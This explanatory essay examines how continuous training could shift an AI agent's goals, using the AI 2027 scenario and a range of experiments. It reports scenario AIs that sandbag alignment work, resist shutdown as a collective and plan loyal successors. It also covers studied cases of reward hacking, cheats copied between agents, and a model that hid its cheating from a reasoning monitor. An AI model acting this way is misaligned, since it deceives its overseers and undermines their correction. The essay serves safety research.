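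Limits on pretraining would not capture Agent-2's progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its post-training. Jared Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which is how OpenBrain trains Agent-2 every day.

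In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose letting companies spend only a fixed share of their computing power on making AI more capable, instead of limiting the model itself. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In Dean's forecast for early 2027, OpenBrain spends 71% of its computing power on synthetic data, training and research experiments. If all three counted toward the limit, a 15% cap would cut them by almost four-fifths, whether OpenBrain updated Agent-2 daily or once a year. Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

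## Why might an agent's goals shift under continuous training?

In *AI 2027*, updates change a model's goals as well as its skills, which makes it more important to compare the model with its last approved version. A goal here is a result that an agent's behaviour reliably tends towards in many situations, whether or not anyone wrote it down. OpenBrain can't set such goals directly, but it can write the Spec, train a model to follow it, and look for signs in the model's behaviour that the training worked.

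### From Agent-2 to Agent-4

Agent-2 is mostly aligned, meaning that its goals largely match the Spec, though it flatters people a little and repeats OpenBrain's line on some subjects. Agent-3 is misaligned but not hostile. It is honest only about things OpenBrain can check during training, and otherwise does what looks good to the company. Copies of Agent-3 try to some extent to make Agent-4 follow the Spec. They fail for much the same reasons as the human staff, who can't reliably tell success from failure and whose managers won't give up performance for safety.

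In the scenario, Agent-4 works against OpenBrain. Its jumble of drives roughly amounts to continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. It deliberately does poor work on the few alignment projects that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of the Spec. Individual copies don't resist being switched off, which is routine in ordinary research, but the collective tries to preserve itself. Agent-4 cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects, though *AI 2027* says in a footnote that it is quite plausible Agent-4 would care about human welfare to some extent.

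### How training changes the goals

After pretraining, Agent-3 can imitate almost any kind of author. Training in good conduct then fixes it in the role of a good assistant, but problems begin when it is later trained on long tasks.

Suppose Agent-3 reports on a method that worked in two of five runs. If the grader doesn't check, "The method works" may score better than a list of all five results. Training can encourage this without removing the rule against lying, by narrowing what the model treats as a lie so that it no longer includes convenient phrasing or claims the model isn't sure about.

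Training can also make honesty less important to the model without changing what honesty means. The assistant is supposed to be helpful and harmless as well as honest, so the model may come to treat a lie as acceptable when a task requires one.

Training can also turn means into ends. Information, resources and the staff's good opinion are useful for nearly any task, and Agent-3 at first seeks them in order to be a better assistant. Reasoning from that goal every time uses computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training favours skipping the step, until the model seeks these things for their own sake.

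In *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo (2025) adds that training can change a model's beliefs without changing its goals. He compares this to a young engineer who thinks the US military is unethical, gets a lucrative offer from a defence contractor and starts to believe the military is good. Suppose the Spec tells Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests, and Agent-3 sometimes stops to consider whether its work does. Those pauses take time away from scored tasks, so training favours the convenient conclusion that the work is fine. OpenBrain could remove every case in which the model concluded otherwise from the training data, but Kokotajlo thinks this would still push the model towards that conclusion, because all the remaining examples would contain it.

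All these changes come from what training rewards. Perfect honesty didn't earn the highest scores, so Agent-4 didn't become perfectly honest. A company could produce the same faults by training a model once, with the same tasks and graders, and then freezing its weights.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, also disagree about which goals training would produce. Each estimated how likely various kinds of goal were to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. They gave 50%, 80% and 50%, respectively, for goals that merely correlated with high scores in training; 50%, 5% and 20% for the pursuit of reward itself; and 25%, 5% and 40% for the Spec as written. The figures can add up to more than 100% because an agent can have several kinds of goal at once.

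### What does daily updating add?

Continuous training gives a model more time to exploit mistakes in the scoring. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal) describes a familiar example. When researchers train a language model against a fixed automatic scorer, the model eventually learns to use words such as "wedding" and "family" because they score well. Researchers therefore limit the number of training steps. A loop with no planned end has no such limit, so OpenBrain would have to keep improving its graders.

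Each version can also pass its faults to the next. In the appendix's account, Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, and the previous day's version generates much of the data in the daily loop. Kokotajlo's supplement goes further than the main story and has Agent-3 train on records of its earlier versions doing AI research. If an agent exaggerates its results in 1% of attempts, and the scoring makes this habit 5% more common each day, it would appear in about 19% of attempts after 60 days. If the scoring instead made it 5% less common each day, it would almost disappear.

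Whether the graders do that depends partly on who they are. Agent-2 helps people supervise Agent-3, while copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade Agent-4. A grader with the same loose idea of honesty as the model won't mark it down for exaggerating. Agent-3 is also worse at alignment research than at making AI more capable, because OpenBrain trained it far more on capabilities work, and it has learned to share the company's optimism. AI 2027 allows that a more careful arrangement might have solved the problem of supervising the graders.

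Finally, continuous training has no natural stopping point for checking the model. Before a release, somebody has to decide that the model is good enough, but a nightly update can go ahead without that decision. OpenBrain could still schedule a full review, but the training process doesn't require one, and having rivals close behind gives the company a reason to skip it.

### Small biases and random changes

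A year of small updates could change a model's goals without any single day looking unusual. Suppose OpenBrain could measure on one scale how far the goals have moved since its last full check. Each update moves them by 0.01 in the same direction, because the scoring slightly favours that direction. It also adds a random change with a standard deviation of 0.1, equally likely to go either way.

After *n* updates, the bias has moved the goals by 0.01*n*. The random changes partly cancel, so their typical total is only 0.1√*n*.

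| Updates | Movement from bias | Typical movement from random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 365 | 3.65 | 1.9 |

On the first day, the bias is a tenth of the typical random change. The accumulated bias equals the typical accumulated random change after 100 updates and is almost twice as large after a year.

Suppose OpenBrain compares each version with the previous day's and investigates any change larger than 0.3. It would investigate about once a year with or without the bias, so this check would be almost useless for detecting the bias. If it instead compares the model with the fixed starting version after a year and investigates any movement larger than 2, it would investigate about 81% of the time with the bias and about 30% of the time without it. Even without the bias, the alarm would be correct, because random changes would have moved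 the goals that far.

OpenBrain could get the same result by adding up the daily changes it measures, since their sum is the total movement. It would miss the problem if it judged each change separately and discarded the small ones.

The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. A bias of 0.001 would need 10,000 updates, or about 27 years, to match the random changes. The calculation also assumes that the bias never changes direction, that the random changes are independent, and that nothing pulls the goals back. Real goals probably don't fit on one scale. A model could become more honest about code and less honest about politics in the same month, and their average might hardly change.

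The remedy depends on whether training biases an agent's goals in one direction or changes them at random. A reader of Clymer and colleagues' post objected that if training for success at tasks produces bad goals, this isn't really drift, because the developer is training for something other than good conduct. Most of the goal change in the scenario is of this kind, so OpenBrain would need to change what it rewards. Making updates smaller or less frequent wouldn't be enough.

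### Agents that learn from their work

OpenBrain chooses most of Agent-2's training tasks, but an agent that learned from its customers could change in ways that no developer had planned. In their 2026 LessWrong sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues consider how such an agent's goals might change. Their post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this could happen: through the rewards the agent receives during use, through its own reflection, and through the spread of values between copies.

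Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad conduct, but an agent that keeps learning afterwards adapts to whatever its job rewards. People can change in a similar way. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople can become more manipulative. Subramani and colleagues also mention an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. Such an agent could learn to deceive more generally even if no one intended it, because developers poorly understand how narrow training affects behaviour elsewhere.

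Choosing the tasks in advance doesn't guarantee good rewards either, as Agent-3's training shows.

An agent might also change its goals by reflecting on them. The researcher Richard Ngo calls replacing many separate values with a simpler one that covers them all "value systematisation". For example, a person who cares about kindness, fairness and keeping promises might become a utilitarian and see all of these as ways to increase welfare. The new principle gives clear answers in unfamiliar cases, but the person's friends may find some of those answers horrifying.

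An agent might reconsider its goals for practical reasons, such as conflicting instructions or a situation in which nobody has worked out what people want. A change in its beliefs could also change its goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and inferred that it makes little sense to care greatly about your own future while being indifferent to other people. Similarly, an AI that values conscious beings might change its mind about what consciousness is.

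Seth Herd, one of Subramani's co-authors, gives a smaller example in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*. A person who is asked for five dollars may wonder what to do the next hundred times it happens. People don't run the world, so they seldom go on to ask how their values would apply if they did. A very capable AI might find that question relevant, and its answer could extend its goals to situations far from those in which its developer trained and tested them.

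Reflection matters more when an agent can keep its conclusions for later sessions. Some developers also encourage reflection. Anthropic, for example, says in its constitution for Claude (its equivalent of the Spec) that it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.

Subramani and colleagues take two objections seriously in *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*. Agents may reflect only on their strategies, not their main goals, or their original goals may be good enough to survive reflection. They suspect that agents will reflect on their goals at some point, but call for more work on how likely this is. A bookkeeping agent has an obvious use for better strategies, but it's less clear why it would need to decide whether bookkeeping is worthwhile.

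If many copies of an agent share a memory bank or receive the same weight updates, a change in one can spread to the others. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that an initially aligned AI could become a consistent schemer through updates to its long-term memory. Mallen is most worried about values that favour long-term influence, because a copy that holds them has a reason to pass them on to others.

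*AI 2027* includes this process too. Agent-4's copies think so fast that the collective goes through about a decade of history in two months, which gives new ideas plenty of time to spread and change.

A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* expects the spread of written memories to be a weaker and more benign influence than reinforcement learning. The commenter argues that if training didn't produce power-seeking values, they are very unlikely to appear later through memory. The argument is weaker if a developer worked hard to prevent scheming during training and then did nothing further. It is also less reassuring for OpenBrain than for a company that freezes its models' weights, since OpenBrain never stops reinforcement learning.

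The routes can reinforce each other. A sales agent might learn to pressure reluctant customers, conclude on reflection that influence is generally worth having, and save that conclusion where other copies of the agent will read it. If the memory is in plain text, a person might notice the entry and delete it. But text is also easy to copy, so an agent whose personality is stored mostly in files could spread that personality without anyone stealing the model's weights. Subramani and colleagues consider all three routes much more dangerous if people can't read the updates, and if nothing limits how far the agent can move from the checkpoint its developer tested.

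### Could training fix goals in place?

Continuous training might instead make an agent's goals more stable. A model plays the "training game" if it makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its developers but knowingly ignores their intentions when that would score better. *AI 2027* says Agent-3 is arguably doing this already, and compares it to a teenager who has learned to smile and nod through lectures on politics and morality. More lectures have little effect on the teenager's opinions.

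One possible reason is that, under the update rule for reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from attempts that all score the same. Suppose half of Agent-3's attempts at a report come from reasoning about how to help OpenBrain, and half from reasoning about how to gain its trust and use that trust later. If the reports are equally good and the graders see only the reports, every attempt gets the same score, so training doesn't favour either goal.

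Kokotajlo expects goals to change less as training continues. One reason is that the amount of change may depend on the logarithm of training time, in which case goals would move as far between day 1 and day 10 as between day 10 and day 100. That would contradict the calculation above, which assumes a constant bias, and a developer would learn most by checking early.

Kokotajlo also thinks that repeatedly updating the same weights while the tasks or the Spec keep changing should eventually help stabilize the model's goals. Perhaps a model that has faced many sets of graders learns to work out what the current ones reward, and no longer needs to change anything deeper. He isn't confident about this, and suggests that in the long run the result of training may not depend on the model's history at all.

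This fits awkwardly with the story, in which Agent-4's goals keep evolving during its online training. The two accounts are compatible if Agent-3 hadn't fully learned to play the training game, or if Agent-4's new learning methods were strong enough to change goals that had settled. The scenario doesn't specify which explanation applies.

Gaming may not protect a model's goals for long. Working out how to please the graders takes computation, so the same pressure that turns means into ends might favour a model that simply does the work. Even if gaming scored as well as doing the work, random changes to the model's goals could still build up. Later training can also weaken earlier tendencies. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training a model on documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear after it was trained to reason.

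Stable goals are desirable only if they were good when they stabilized. If Agent-2's goals had stabilized, OpenBrain would have kept a mostly aligned model. But if goals stabilize only after long-task training has distorted them, further safety training may improve little more than the model's surface behavior.

### Would errors cancel, or could OpenBrain correct them?

Random changes to an agent's goals only partly cancel out, and they might tend toward misalignment. Clymer and colleagues compare an aligned model to a warm pot in a cold room. The pot's heat spreads out because there are far more ways for it to be spread out than concentrated, and there may likewise be far more ways for a model to be misaligned than aligned. But a developer would notice and correct most kinds of misalignment. To last, misalignment has to stay hidden while the model performs well, which, like alignment, is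 a very specific condition.

The argument therefore holds only if hidden misalignment is much more common than alignment among models that score equally well. Training must also be able to move a model from alignment to hidden misalignment without passing through versions that score worse. Clymer and colleagues see little evidence that current models meet the first condition, and they guess that alignment drift either won't happen or will be too slow to matter.

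They are also optimistic because developers may select for stability without trying to. Suppose 99% of AI systems become misaligned after a day and the other 1% after a year. If developers catch and replace the failures, the stable systems soon dominate. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, the aligned share fell only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. When stable agents were rarer at the start, more misaligned ones escaped detection before the drift slowed. Such selection helps OpenBrain less than a company with many separate models, because OpenBrain has one central set of weights and would have to train several variants to choose from.

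Daily updates also allow daily corrections. If Agent-3 misbehaves in a new situation on Monday, OpenBrain could train it on better responses that night instead of waiting months for the next release. Subramani and colleagues suggest that each day's update include a small amount of character training, which teaches a model stable values and a consistent personality. They aren't sure, though, that a method that teaches skills well will teach character equally well.

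In the calculation above, even a weak correction makes a large difference. If each update also removes 2% of the total movement since the full check, the bias levels off at 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5 instead of reaching 3.65 after a year. The typical random movement also levels off at about 0.5.

This works only if OpenBrain can tell where the goals should be. If its graders mistake a shift of 3 for no shift every day, the goals will settle at about 3.5, and the graders will rate them as nearly correct.

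Correction can also make the graders less reliable. In another of Clymer and colleagues' simulations, a detector flags misalignment and training reduces whatever the detector flags, partly by making the model more aligned and partly by making the detector easier to fool. Alignment fell all the way to zero unless they assumed that fooling the detector would make the model worse at its other work. With that penalty, alignment fell only part of the way, and with a large enough penalty the model stayed aligned.

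A developer could avoid some of this by keeping a frozen checkpoint outside the loop. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests letting the updated model write until its output differs too much from what the last checkpoint before deployment would have written, then switching to that checkpoint. The developer should also be able to undo an update. Both measures rely on the old checkpoint being trustworthy, and using it loses some of what the model has learned since.

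In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain responds to the warnings about Agent-4 with a quick fix, changing the Spec and retraining the model a little with a new technique. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4 keeps the same goals and becomes more careful.

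## What do experiments show about goal drift, and what limits it?

Training a model on one task can change its behaviour on others, but the size of the effect has varied widely across experiments. Some models became openly hostile after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, while others hardly changed after training on mathematics. Most of the experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones and only a tiny fraction of the training Agent-2 receives.

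The experiments also measure behaviour, because nobody can measure goals directly. A tester can count how often a model refuses harmful requests or cheats on a test. If the refusal rate falls, the model's goals may have changed, or training may have made it worse at recognising harmful requests.

### Training on bad behaviour

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Kaplan, whose 30-question test measures drift towards seeking power, describes the best-known case, an experiment by Betley and colleagues. They trained a model to write insecure code, with no other instruction. It then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, saying for example that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers deliberately chose bad examples, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would have this effect.

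MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a model learned to cheat on coding tests, for example by making a program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed. The researchers evaluated checkpoints throughout training and treated hacking as having started once hacks succeeded in more than 2% of attempts. At that point, misalignment rose on all their evaluations at once, including ones that gave the model opportunities for blackmail and a realistic coding job it could sabotage.

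This is closer to Agent-2's training, because the bad behaviour came from reinforcement learning with flawed scoring. It also resembles the quick fix in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Standard safety training made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. However, two released Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no misalignment on the same tests, so reinforcement learning doesn't always have this result.

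### Models that train themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025) studied models that produce their own training material, as Agent-2 does. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between setting coding tasks and solving them. The researchers ran it for 200 steps on two versions of Qwen2.5, each with 7 billion weights. Every 10 steps, they measured how often the model responded safely to harmful requests.

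The safe rate drifted down throughout the run, even though the tasks contained no openly harmful material. The researchers also found declines in larger models that others had trained with similar methods, including one with 70 billion parameters. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising what it recently failed at, stopped refusing some harmful instructions. After the training, it no longer avoided phishing websites.

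A run of 200 steps is short compared with a year of daily updates, and one of the two models tested every 10 steps was a base model, which had little training in good conduct to lose. But the decline was gradual, as one would expect if each update did a small amount of damage.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, found much smaller effects from reinforcement learning. They trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which had already been trained to behave well, on mathematics or programming problems. They then measured 15 aspects of the models' behavior, such as truthfulness, flattery and willingness to accept shutdown.

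Training the models to imitate worked solutions moved the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points. Of these scores, 28 improved and 30 got worse. Reinforcement learning moved the scores by an average of 1.53 points. Of 60 results, 47 stayed, with high confidence, within 5 points of the original model's score, and three clearly moved more than that.

The two studies are hard to compare because they used different models and tests. Elcock and colleagues' reinforcement learning also penalized moving away from the starting model and used fixed sets of problems that people had chosen. If those differences explain the result, OpenBrain could avoid much of the damage by choosing its tasks carefully and keeping each update close to a trusted version. As with forgetting, its recordings of human workers would be a bigger worry than its coding challenges.

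A model can also seem safe but become unsafe after a single update. For *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights to have this weakness. One update on harmless instructions made its safety score collapse. The score stayed low after hundreds more updates, including on harmless data that the researchers hadn't used to create the weakness. Nobody knows whether ordinary training ever produces such a model. If it did, researchers could learn little from testing Agent-2 about how it would behave the next day.

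Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a theory of why later training can undo earlier training in good behavior. In their equations, new data pushes the model toward better or worse behavior, while a separate "rebound force" depends on how aligned the model already is and grows stronger as its range of answers narrows.

### Do the changes add up?

A year of updates is dangerous mainly if the changes accumulate. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) measured how a model's internal responses to general text changed over seven rounds of training. If *d*₁ is the change in the first round, *d*₂ the change in the second and so on, accumulation can be measured by the ratio

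*R* = |*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₇|² / (|*d*₁|² + |*d*₂|² + … + |*d*₇|²).

*R* is 7 if every round makes the same change, about 1 if the changes are random and independent, and less than 1 if later rounds partly undo earlier ones. In the experiment, *R* was between 0.15 and 0.56 for every training method and subject, which means much of the change cancelled out.

This is encouraging, but seven rounds are too few to reveal a weak bias. With the bias and random changes from the earlier example of goals moving along a scale, the expected *R* would be about 4.6 after a year but only 1.06 after seven updates, almost the same as with no bias. The experiment also measured internal responses, and a model's conduct could move in one direction while most of its other responses moved back and forth.

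Elcock and colleagues tested models' behavior at several checkpoints during training. In one model that learned mathematics by imitation, the score for following instructions had fallen by 7.39 points at the first checkpoint and 11.83 at the last. More than 60% of the drop had occurred by the first checkpoint, which fits Kokotajlo's expectation that change slows as training continues. In some other runs, flattery got worse and then partly recovered. During the recovery, the model kept moving further from its starting point internally, so it was not simply returning to its old state. Under reinforcement learning, most scores stayed close to where they had started.

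### Drift with frozen weights

An agent's goals can drift during a single session, without any training. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to abandon the original goal, though some kept to it much better than others. The agents also became more likely to continue patterns in the text they had already read as the session grew longer. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same code, also concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

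Starting a new session removes this kind of drift, unless the agent saves what happened or its developer trains on the record.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied how past rewards affect an agent's choices. The agent could solve mathematics problems with a programming tool, which deducted 0.7 points, or by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agent first solved up to five easy problems, with its choice and reward added to its context window after each one, and then faced hard ones.

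The researchers had trained one version of Qwen3-4B to use the tool. With no history, it used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems and got 59.2% of them right. After five easy problems, it used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems and got 45.2% of them right.

Han and colleagues describe this as a drift towards self-interest, but the agent's new habit lost it points. Using the tool less often saved about 0.2 points per hard problem (0.401 × 0.5), while the extra mistakes lost 0.7 (0.14 × 5). The agent seems to have wrongly applied a lesson from easy problems to hard ones. Its weights never changed, so this isn't evidence that training would give it a lasting preference for answering without the tool.

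Stored memory can carry such lessons into later sessions. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The agent summarises strategies from its past attempts and reads the summaries before new tasks. After three rounds of ordinary programming problems, it went from refusing almost all harmful coding requests to refusing only about half.

They also simulated 100 rounds of conversations between a customer service agent and its customers. The agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its behavior suddenly got much worse. A few rounds earlier, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. In a similar test with invented memories, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had worked well with earlier patients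 in those memories.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents wrote code for problems with a faulty test that rejected correct code. The instructions prohibited code that worked around the test, so an honest agent could either submit correct code and fail or report the fault.

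In the main experiments, which used a model called gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a file showing their teammates' code, which the software marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Seeing that someone had cheated was often enough to make agents cheat too, even if the cheat had failed review. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Because the test was faulty, the cheat was the only working example the agents had, which gave them a reason to copy it.

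Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found the opposite order, with an earlier Claude model copying cheats much more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

The habit of cheating mostly didn't carry over to a new conversation, which is the most relevant finding for continuous training. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

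All the agents had fixed weights, and Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a training set. A cheat could easily enter the training set in a loop like Agent-2's, because the tests used to accept it are also used to score it.

In a similar case, a way of cheating spread among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. It saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

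Bad conduct doesn't always spread, even when agents can see each other's choices. Han and colleagues had eight agents play a game in which collusion was rewarded only if enough agents joined in. When two or four colluders were enough, early success encouraged more agents to collude in later rounds. When it took six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. Training against collusion lowered the starting rate of collusion but didn't stop it from rising when collusion was rewarded.

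In real incidents, it is harder to tell whether agents influenced each other or would have misbehaved anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a group of agents that shared exploits on a message board. They probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw.

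### What reduces drift?

Several remedies have measurable effects, but none of those in the table restored the original conduct.

| Remedy | Measure | Without remedy | With remedy | Original level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty for distance from the starting model (Elcock and colleagues) | average change in conduct scores | 4.68 points | 2.29 points | 0 |
| Safety training after self-training (Shao and colleagues) | safe responses to harmful requests | 59.5% | 62.75% | above 62.75% |
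| Telling an agent to treat memories as references, not rules (Shao and colleagues) | refusals of harmful coding requests | 54.4% | 66.9% | 99.4% |
| The same instruction in service, sales, medicine and finance (Shao and colleagues) | actions that harmed users or the business | 71.8% | 51.4% | 0% with no memory |
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance (Vaid) | agents that copied a cheat | 96% | 68% | 7% when alone |

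The penalty in the first row halved the average change in scores from imitation training, but it undid some improvements as well as some declines.

This cost is partly unavoidable, because a limit on change is also a limit on learning. Suppose a developer keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the tested one at or below *D* for a certain kind of task. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome on that task can then change by at most

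√(*D*/2).

If *D* is 0.02, the model's success rate and its rate of harmful answers can each rise by at most 10 percentage points. But a rare behaviour that the tested model showed once in 10,000 attempts could become about 60 times as common without exceeding the limit.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can move a model's wording away from ordinary language, and that a developer can't limit this drift without also limiting the expected reward. In experiments, the wording drifted most on tasks that were new to the model, which are the tasks OpenBrain needs for progress. These findings are about language, not goals, but the drift could make the model's reasoning harder for people to check.

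In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues similarly think that limited updates may be enough for most office jobs, but that the hardest work, such as research in mathematics or cancer, might need changes to the weights with no fixed limit.

A developer may also want an agent's behaviour to change, for example after a new law. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) therefore proposes training on current preferences while penalising distance from earlier approved versions of the model. A strong penalty preserves good behaviour along with any behaviour that people have since decided is wrong.

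### Readable memory

When drift comes from stored memory, removing the memory can remove the drift. Shao and colleagues tested seven leading models in service, sales, medicine and finance, and none acted unsafely without its memories. Removing all of an agent's memories also removes everything useful it had learned, so it is better to delete only the harmful entries.

Plain text makes that easier. For example, someone could find the service agent's record of the refund and delete it or add an explanation. Subramani and colleagues note that a filter can check what an agent kept, not just what it saw.

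Developers may still find it hard to tell which entry caused a failure. *SEABench* (2026) uses paired runs of agents that change their own memory, skills and control rules, and traces later failures to particular earlier changes. This could help a developer delete one bad lesson and keep the rest.

But people or monitoring software must read the memory in time. The DeepMind agent recorded its trick openly, and the trick still spread. In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents helped most before the software had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was marked as accepted.

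### Repeated character training

Subramani and colleagues propose adding a little character training before each daily release, but they report no experiment testing it. Cursor releases new versions of Composer as often as every five hours, but Jackson and colleagues describe no character training in that loop.

The nearest measurement comes from Shao and colleagues, who gave a model one short course of safety training after self-training. This raised the safe rate by 3.25 points but did not return the model to its starting level, and it used extra computation. Smaller amounts of safety training throughout the run might have worked better by correcting each loss of safety before the next one, or their effects might have worn off just as quickly.

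According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training a personality into a model works more reliably than asking for it in a prompt, but as of 2026 the main trade-offs are unknown. The discussion of *A list of research directions in character training* describes the first open-source method. A stronger model answers with a document of principles in front of it, and a weaker model learns to give similar answers without seeing the document. OpenBrain could use this method on a small model but not on Agent-4, because it has no stronger model to act as the teacher.

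### Filtering the training data

A filter for harmful text would probably have helped the Absolute-Zero models little, because their coding tasks contained no openly harmful material. Filtering out cheats is more promising. If a reviewer as accurate as Vaid's checked 10,000 cheats, it would let about 58 into the training data. Real cheats may be harder to recognise than the ones Vaid's reviewer checked, which all exploited one faulty test.

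How the developer uses the reviewer's verdict also matters. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and caught it cheating. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions. Subramani and colleagues suggest withholding the update whenever a monitor rejects an output, so the agent doesn't learn from it. A loop that rewards only approved outputs could still favour cheats the monitor misses.

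Anthropic's researchers found that adding one line to the training prompt, saying that reward hacking was acceptable, reduced the damage from cheats that do get through. They suspect that models associate cheating with misalignment in general because the two go together in the text they first learned from, and that giving permission breaks the association. A blog post on the study, *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), argues that a change that depends on wording a prompt well is not a fix. The line doesn't stop the cheating, so a developer would still have to repair the scoring.

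### Rolling back an update

If these measures fail to stop drift, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends testing every retrained model against a frozen version before release and keeping the old checkpoint in case the new one fails.

This loses more learning the longer the developer takes to notice the problem. Cursor would lose about five hours of training if it rejected the latest version of Composer. If OpenBrain discovered in September 2027 that Agent-4 had been drifting for a month, it would lose a month of training at a time when its research was moving extremely fast. It would keep the research results and the training tasks, so it could repeat some of the training with better scoring.

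If OpenBrain had saved a checkpoint every day for a year, it could use about nine tests to find when a clear, lasting fault began, starting with the middle checkpoint and repeatedly halving the period that remained. This would work well for a sudden collapse like the service agent's, but would be much less useful for a gradual decline like the one in Absolute-Zero, where no single update caused most of the damage. OpenBrain would then have to choose how much drift to accept to keep more of the learning.

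Internal measurements might reveal a problem sooner. Elcock and colleagues measured the distance between a model's internal activity on examples of good conduct and on examples of bad conduct, before and after training. Changes in this distance correlated with changes in conduct, with absolute correlations from 0.57 for coordination with other AIs to 0.95 for power-seeking. These models were small and not deceptive, so Agent-4's internal activity might be harder to interpret.

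Returning to an old checkpoint doesn't help if that checkpoint already has the weakness. The fragile model in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* would lose its good behavior again after the next harmless update. OpenBrain would have to return to a version from before the weakness appeared, and it might not be able to identify that version with ordinary behavioral tests.
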